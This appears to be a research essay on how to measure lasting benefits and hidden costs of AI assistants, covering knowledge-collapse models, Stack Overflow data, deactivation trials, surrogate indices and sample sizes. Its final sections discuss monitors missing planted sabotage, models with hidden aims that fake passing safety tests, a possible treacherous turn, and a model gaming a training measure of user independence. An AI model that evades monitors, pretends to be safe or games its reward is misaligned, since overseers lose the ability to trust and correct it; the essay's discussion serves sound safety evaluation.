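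Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in two extensions. In one, AI adds a fixed amount to the stock of general knowledge each period, which makes total collapse impossible. In the earlier numerical example, AI contributions of 0.17 per period would hold the stock at 0.74 even if people contributed nothing, and 0.33 would hold it at 1. A more accurate assistant still reduces human effort and lowers the stock.

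But that last result assumes that AI's contribution stays fixed while its advice improves. In reality, the same advances may improve both. In the other extension, a more accurate assistant similarly becomes better at pooling what people know. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy grows without limit if pooling improves slowly enough, but the proof doesn't cover faster improvement.

Progress in 2026 makes it hard to defend the assumption that AI's contribution to general knowledge is fixed or negligible in mathematics. AI systems have solved major open problems, and in many cases software can check the proofs line by line. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated this exception by distinguishing fields with a quick, objective test of correctness from fields where checking is slow or expensive. Mathematics may therefore keep gaining general knowledge even if mathematicians make less effort.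 The same may not happen with parenting, local politics or the side effects of a new drug, where someone has to observe what happens to people.

The results in mathematics also raise the question of who needs to hold the knowledge. The model assumes that people must themselves combine general knowledge with the assistant's personal advice. But assistants already explain both how diseases work and what a particular symptom might mean. If an assistant could reliably supply and apply both kinds of knowledge, a decline in human understanding would harm decisions less. People would then depend on the assistant, and the harm would be lost skills and influence more than worse choices.

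Unchecked AI output could also make shared knowledge worse. Models trained on text from earlier models can lose accuracy and variety, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how this could leave people worse off. In one example, two people work on a joint project. Doing the work without AI takes each person effort valued at 2 and produces a benefit of 4.5, which the two share equally. Using AI takes effort valued at only 1.5, but the AI's output gets worse as more people use it.

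People in the example switch to AI until half of them use it, when AI work is worth 3.5. Someone who switches saves 0.5 in effort but reduces the benefit by 1, and their partner bears half of that loss. The switch therefore leaves the user no better or worse off and their partner 0.5 worse off. Average welfare falls from 2.5 to 2.25. In the same model, AI raises welfare for work that nobody would have done without it, such as routine transcription. For work that people would have done anyway, AI raises welfare only if the drop in quality when everyone uses it is smaller than the effort each person saves. In the example, that drop would be 2 and the saving is 0.5. Developers can limit the drop by filtering their training data and testing answers.

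### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The best evidence that assistants reduce public contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where ChatGPT was restricted. A general loss of interest in such sites is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that people also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

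These findings support one step in the argument, that people who get private answers contribute less in public, but they do not show that programmers as a group know less. Some of the discussion may have moved to private chats or company websites, where researchers cannot see it. A solution in a company's internal guide still helps colleagues, but people outside the company cannot use it. Programmers might also put the time they save on routine questions into open-source software or better documentation, which a count of questions on one website would not measure.

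The fall in questions on Stack Overflow also doesn't show whether a tipping point is near. That would depend on whether contributions keep falling as the public stock of knowledge becomes less useful, and on how much AI adds in return. Kallel and El Louadi suggest watching for a decline in the quality of AI's advice, which they expect if models depend on a shrinking supply of human knowledge. In programming, where the fall in public questions is best documented, AI has become far more capable since 2022. That counts against a rapid collapse, but code can be tested by running it, so AI developers can keep improving their models at programming without new answers from people. A decline would be more likely to appear first in subjects where answers can't be tested this way.

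## What evidence would tell a lasting benefit from a hidden cost

In the first month, a lasting benefit and a hidden cost can look the same. A person's letters improve whether an assistant is teaching them to write or writing the letters for them. To tell the difference, researchers have to find out what happens later or what the person can do without the assistant. Each study design can do this for only some outcomes.

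### Taking the assistant away

Removal tests, in which people work without the AI, require the fewest resources, but their timing matters. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, only a second test, a week later, showed that gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them.

Trattner has turned this kind of test into a detailed protocol for AI tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. The protocol randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups. In the first, the AI gives its verdict immediately. In the second, it shows the evidence and asks for the person's own judgement before revealing its verdict. The third group practises without AI, and the fourth spends the same time on something unrelated. One or two weeks later, everyone judges claims without AI. These claims are new, so people can't rely on remembered answers.

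The protocol keeps two quantities apart:

- epistemic transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with AI − later unaided accuracy after the alternative
- tool-removal cost = accuracy with the tool now − accuracy without it now

In Trattner's invented example, people later judge 70% of claims correctly without AI if they practised with it, 70% if they practised alone and 60% if they did not practise. Having the tool at hand adds 20 points. The transfer effect of practising with AI is zero compared with practising alone and 10 points compared with not practising. People who practised with AI therefore learned as much as those who practised alone, but a critic who saw only the 20-point drop when the tool was removed might conclude that it had damaged their judgement.

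A test after two weeks can't show what happens over months, so Trattner recommends longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at work or school. Longer studies also need a comparison group that doesn't use AI. In a four-week study that Trattner describes, people's accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined from week to week, but everyone in the study used AI, so the decline might have had another cause.

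### Paying users to stop

A removal test measures particular skills, often within an hour, while a deactivation experiment takes the product away for weeks and can measure how people spend their time, whom they see and how they feel. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) used this design to study Facebook in *The welfare effects of social media*. They asked 2,844 American users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then randomly chose some of them to deactivate and checked that they had.

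People who left Facebook for an experiment spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it, which suggests that the usual estimates of consumer surplus are too high.

The same test on AI users would show whether the $172 billion estimate for generative AI is also too high. If their price fell after the break, the break might have weakened a habit, or they might have found good alternatives. Either way, the original price would have overstated what they lose by going without AI.

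Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran two larger trials before the 2020 US election. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The comparison groups stopped for only the first week, a design Zhao and colleagues borrowed when they gave their own comparison group a one-day break. If even a short break has lasting effects, this design will understate the effect of the longer one.

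Stopping is also different from never having started. If five years of using an assistant had ended someone's friendship, two weeks without the assistant would probably not restore it, so the experiment could miss the harm. The experiment could also overstate AI's benefit, because a person who gives it up may fall behind colleagues who keep using it.

### Comparing people who started at different times

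Researchers can compare people who adopted AI in different months, as Strömberg and colleagues did with Chinese pupils, without asking anyone to stop using it. This shows how people use tools they chose themselves. Gabriel Demombynes of the World Bank warns that the effects of such unsupervised use could far outweigh the gains from controlled applications, which a trial of a carefully designed tutor would not reveal. The comparison can also cover years. In the Chinese data, the loss on entrance exams took about two years to reach full size, so a one-term trial would have missed most of it.

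The weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that something else may have changed at the same time. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares how grades changed after generative AI became available in courses where AI could do more of the work and in courses where it could do less. In the simplest comparison, grades rose by 0.039 grade points more in the courses where AI could do more, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.11.

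But the pandemic had disrupted grades shortly before AI arrived. If its effects had faded by then, the right baseline is the years before the pandemic, and the estimate falls to 0.010. If they persisted, the researchers have to subtract them, which gives yet another estimate. Data on more students would make each estimate more precise but would not show which assumption is correct.

Studies that rely on staggered adoption also need a comparison group of people who have not started using AI. About 80% of the Chinese pupils were using it by June 2025, and once nearly everyone uses it, the few who don't may be too unusual to serve as a comparison.

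### Randomising whole schools or workplaces

Most trials assign individuals, which works only if one person's assistant doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose researchers assign whole classes instead, with these invented results:

| Share of the class with AI | Exam score of pupils with AI | Exam score of pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 |
| Half | 68 | 66 |
| All | 64 | – |

Giving AI to everyone lowers scores by 6 points, but a trial inside the mixed class would find that AI raises them by 2. Pupils without AI do worse in the mixed class than in the class where nobody has it, perhaps because the teacher has started to set work that assumes everyone has help. Only a trial that varies the share of AI users between classes would detect this.

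Strömberg and colleagues looked for such effects and found no sign of them. Exam scores among pupils who never used AI were not significantly related to the share of their classmates who did. That is reassuring for the one Chinese county they studied, but they did not assign those shares at random, and competition for jobs or university places extends far beyond a class.

In workplaces, assigning whole teams to work with or without AI would reduce the errors that arise when colleagues in the two groups learn from one another. But no employer or school authority can randomise the public knowledge that programmers share worldwide, so researchers studying it depend on natural comparisons, like those in the research on Stack Overflow.

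### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

The most direct way to learn about long-run effects is to wait, but if a nine-year trial of an assistant started today, the product would probably disappear years before the trial ended. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the late effect sooner by combining two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has measured only early outcomes. The other follows different people for long enough to show how those early outcomes relate to the late one.

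In the simplest version, with two early measures,

predicted late effect = *b*₁ × effect on measure 1 + *b*₂ × effect on measure 2

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ describe how strongly each measure predicts the late outcome in the older data. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point in mathematics predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts a rate 0.3 percentage points higher, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

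For this to work, the experiment must give a fair estimate of the early effects, as a randomised trial does. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, as any safe surrogate requires (surrogacy). Early results must also predict late ones in the same way in both sets of data (comparability).

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the late results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early employment predicts later employment. With six quarters of data, the method came close to the programme's actual long-run effect on employment. The estimate was also more precise than the one from nine years of follow-up, with a 35% smaller standard error, because the index leaves out much of the luck that affects people's later careers.

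*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue customers had actually brought in after 18 months. Choosing which customers to target based on early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

Companies sometimes use a much cruder version. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes "autosurrogates", in which a company uses the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as its estimate of the long-run effect on that metric. An AI developer might assume, for example, that an update that raises satisfaction this week will also raise it next year. The developer would then miss cases where people like an agreeable assistant at first and later regret its advice.

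### When homework stops predicting exams

In the Chinese school study, homework scores were a misleading surrogate for exam scores. AI raised homework scores by 18%, but exam scores fell by 20%. Suppose that among pupils without AI, homework scores 10% higher go with exam scores 8% higher. An index built on homework would then have predicted a rise of about 14% in exam scores.

Surrogacy fails here because AI affects exam results through the practice pupils skip, which homework scores don't capture. Comparability fails too, because the usual link between homework and exam results was reversed among AI users with above-average homework scores. A larger sample would make the prediction more precise but would not correct it.

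Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures, so that a treatment that inflates one of them is less likely to mislead. Homework time is an obvious addition, since it fell sharply among AI users. But in data on pupils without AI, almost nobody finished as fast as the typical AI user, so the index would have to predict such pupils' exam results by extending a trend beyond the data. It might well predict a loss, but there would be little reason to trust the size of that loss.

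A closed-book exam is a better candidate for an early measure of lasting harm. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the loss on regular exams in June 2025 was 21% in grade 9 and 14% in grade 12, compared with 24% and 18% on the entrance exams. Regular exams therefore gave a fair estimate of the eventual loss within six months instead of two years. One county is not enough to establish a general rule, and tests of unaided work would not measure loneliness.

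To check surrogacy, researchers need some cases in which someone waited for the late outcome, in addition to the two datasets that the method combines. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of early measures that have matched long-run results in several studies. For AI assistants, a few long, expensive studies would therefore make many short ones more useful.

### How many people a trial needs

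A trial that compares two equal groups once, at the end, needs roughly this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting the 0.06 SD effect of leaving Facebook takes about 4,360. The two trials before the 2020 election recruited nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University.

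Measuring people before the trial reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in later scores comes from differences that already existed. If *r* is the correlation between the scores before and after, adjusting for the first score multiplies that number by 1 − *r*². Averaging several later measurements also removes some of the noise. With *k* later measurements and the same correlation *r* between every pair of scores, the multiplier is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* − *r*². The table assumes *r* = 0.7.

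| Design for detecting an effect of 0.1 SD | People per group |
|---|---|
| One measurement at the end | 1,570 |
| One before and one at the end | 800 |
| One before and four during or after | 450 |
| Whole classes of 50 randomised, one measurement at the end | 9,260 |

Randomising whole classes requires far more pupils, because pupils who share a teacher tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. If differences between classes account for 10% of the variation in scores, as assumed in the last row, the trial would need about 185 classes in each group. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce this number considerably.

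Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows how much precision repeated measurement can add. A single comparison of groups that size would have a standard error of about 0.08 SD, but the reported result for loneliness implies about 0.045, roughly what they would have achieved by tripling the number of participants. Repeated measurement is less helpful for harms that build up, because averaging over the whole study mixes the small early effects with the larger late ones.

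A null result from a small trial is weak evidence against a small effect. With 175 people per group and one measurement, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 SD but only about a 15% chance of detecting one of 0.1 SD. Even if it found a difference of exactly zero, the confidence interval would run from about −0.21 to 0.21 SD. The many null results that Akbulut and colleagues reported similarly do not rule out small effects of personalisation.

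Short trials can also miss harms that grow slowly. A harm that grew by 0.02 standard deviations (SD) a month would reach about half an SD in two years, which would be serious, but a simple trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect it after one month.

Researchers who want to show that an assistant does no important harm should say in advance how large an effect would matter. Under Trattner's protocol, two outcomes would count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies within limits chosen beforehand. By that standard, most trials of AI assistants that "found no effect" have not ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

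### People who refuse, people who leave and models that change

Like METR's programmers, many ChatGPT users refused to go without AI. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 users, of whom 2,895 were willing to stop for $40 a week. After the other entry requirements and a further survey, 625 took part. Among those in the two-week group who finished the experiment, 19% still used AI at least once when they were supposed to abstain.

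Paying participants more to go without AI would bring in some of the people who value it most. Before the experiment starts, researchers could also record how much each person would need to be paid, as the Facebook study did, and check whether the effects differ between people who ask for more and people who ask for less. If nobody will go without AI, trials can compare two kinds of assistant, such as one that gives answers and one that gives hints. This would show which is better for users, but not whether either is better than having no assistant.

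Drop-out distorts results most when it differs between groups, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment (14% in one group and 26% in the other). Suppose, as an invented example, that the people who left both groups were lonelier than those who stayed by 0.5 SD. Counting them would raise the estimated benefit of stopping from 0.10 to about 0.16 SD. If they were less lonely by the same amount, the estimate would fall to about 0.04 SD. The missing people could therefore matter as much as the treatment.

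Studies also lose more participants the longer they run. Akbulut and colleagues lost nearly 10% of participants between the first and fifth days. A study that lost 5% a month would have only 29% of its participants left after two years. Official records reduce this problem where they exist, because schools and tax offices collect data whether or not people answer a survey. Researchers used such records to follow Chinese pupils for 30 months and Danish workers for two years after ChatGPT's release, but no official record measures loneliness or trust in one's own judgement.

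The assistant also changes during the study. If a research team freezes one version, the result is clear, but few people may still use that version by the end. Letting participants use the current version makes the result apply to ordinary life, but it mixes several models. Trattner recommends saving the model versions, prompts and answers so that later researchers at least know what they are comparing.

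It may be more useful to study features that outlast any one model, such as whether an assistant gives the answer first, agrees with everything or remembers past conversations. These will probably still matter in five years. Researchers can also repeat the same measurement with new users, which is how Strömberg and colleagues saw the loss shrink over time.

### Following ordinary use

*Long-term Measurements*, the August 2026 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, proposes that AI researchers develop measures of how people change as they use a model, collect conversations that span months, and use the results in training. Trials would remain the best way to identify causes. Records of ordinary conversations would show what people do without an assigned schedule, but other events in their lives could explain any change.

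The paper also suggests using simulations, in which one model plays a user and talks to another over many sessions. This lets researchers study dangerous situations, such as an assistant that encourages delusions, without exposing anyone to them. However, simulated users tend to behave less realistically as the sessions accumulate, and they cannot reveal kinds of harm absent from the model's training data. Simulations are therefore better for deciding which harms to look for than for estimating how often they happen.

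The dates in these records matter as much as the words, because a system that measures time by the amount of text would treat ten mentions of low mood in one afternoon the same as ten mentions spread over ten weeks. Estimates of people's mood based on what they type can also be wrong, since someone who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely.

Companies own most of the relevant conversations, and outsiders can rarely study them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users donate their conversation histories, with privacy protections, and call for policies that let public research and private companies inform each other. Donors may differ from other users, but researchers could link their records to tests and questionnaires that company logs don't contain.

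If a developer followed the proposal to use such measures in training and rewarded a model whenever users appeared more independent, the model might learn to make users look independent in conversation without making them so. Researchers would then need a separate measure, not used in training, to find out whether users had really changed.

### Catastrophe, where no trial is possible

Researchers cannot test the risks of superintelligence with a randomized trial, and four years without a disaster rule out only very high yearly risks. They have to rely on indirect evidence about whether the danger is growing and whether safety methods are keeping up.

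Measured trends are one source of evidence. Suppose testers plant the same kinds of sabotage in the work of three successive models, and the monitoring system misses 1% of the cases, then 3%, then 9%. If the pattern continues, it will miss 27% in the next generation. The same approach works for the length of tasks that models can finish alone, or for how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is one point on such a trend. Trends are only a guide, though, and people who expect a treacherous turn think the important change will be abrupt.

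Thresholds fixed in advance make trends harder to explain away. The developer in this example might promise not to release any model if its monitors miss the model's sabotage more than 10% of the time. It would then know, before building the fourth model, that it probably needed better monitoring. Without such a rule, people who have spent a year on a product must decide whether a result is worrying enough to stop its release, as OpenAI had to before it released the GPT-4o update. But a threshold is only useful if the test is good, and a company that sets its own threshold can later change it.

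The most relevant evidence would be tests of whether safe behaviour carries over to stronger systems. Researchers could train a model to behave well in one set of situations, predict how its more capable successor will behave in very different ones, and publish the prediction before running the test. They could also train some models to have a hidden aim and ask a separate team to find it. If methods that worked on one generation of models kept working on the next, people would have more reason to trust them on the one after that.

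Passing a safety test is less reassuring if dangerous models often pass too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and safe models pass the test 95% of the time. If dangerous models pretend well enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimated chance of danger only to 9.5%. If they pass just 30% of the time, it lowers the estimate to 3.4%. Experiments in which researchers plant aims in a model help estimate how often dangerous models would pass, though a model that developed its own aims might hide them better.

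Even a long series of successful predictions would not settle the dispute over the first system that people cannot switch off, because every earlier test would involve systems they can switch off. Repeated failures would be more decisive, because if a method cannot predict the next model, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a much stronger one.

### Findings that should change minds

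Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give people who do not exist yet, and no finding would settle that. The table covers the factual claims each position depends on.

| Position | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it | Is anyone collecting the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present benefits deserve the most weight | After a month without AI, users still want as much money to give it up, and most would not want everyone to lose it | Their price falls sharply after the break, or most would prefer that nobody had AI | Partly. The repeated US survey of AI's value asks people only about giving it up by themselves, and does not ask them again after a break |
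| Repeated use can undo its own benefits | In schools or workplaces assigned to AI by chance, unaided performance or human contact keeps getting worse for years | After two years, people with AI do as well without it as the comparison group and see others as often | Partly. The Chinese records cover 30 months without random assignment, while most trials last days or weeks |
| Today's usefulness says little about catastrophe | Good behaviour in one generation of models repeatedly fails to predict behaviour in the next | Published predictions hold for several generations, including for models with planted aims | Partly. Developers and outside groups test new models, but companies keep some of the most informative evidence private |
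| Some risk of catastrophe is worth accepting | Medicine makes little progress against ageing without much more powerful AI, and extra time does little to improve safety | Limited AI systems help to extend lives substantially, or delay makes later systems much safer | For medicine, yes, through clinical trials and death rates. For safety, there is no agreed measure of how much danger a year's work removes |
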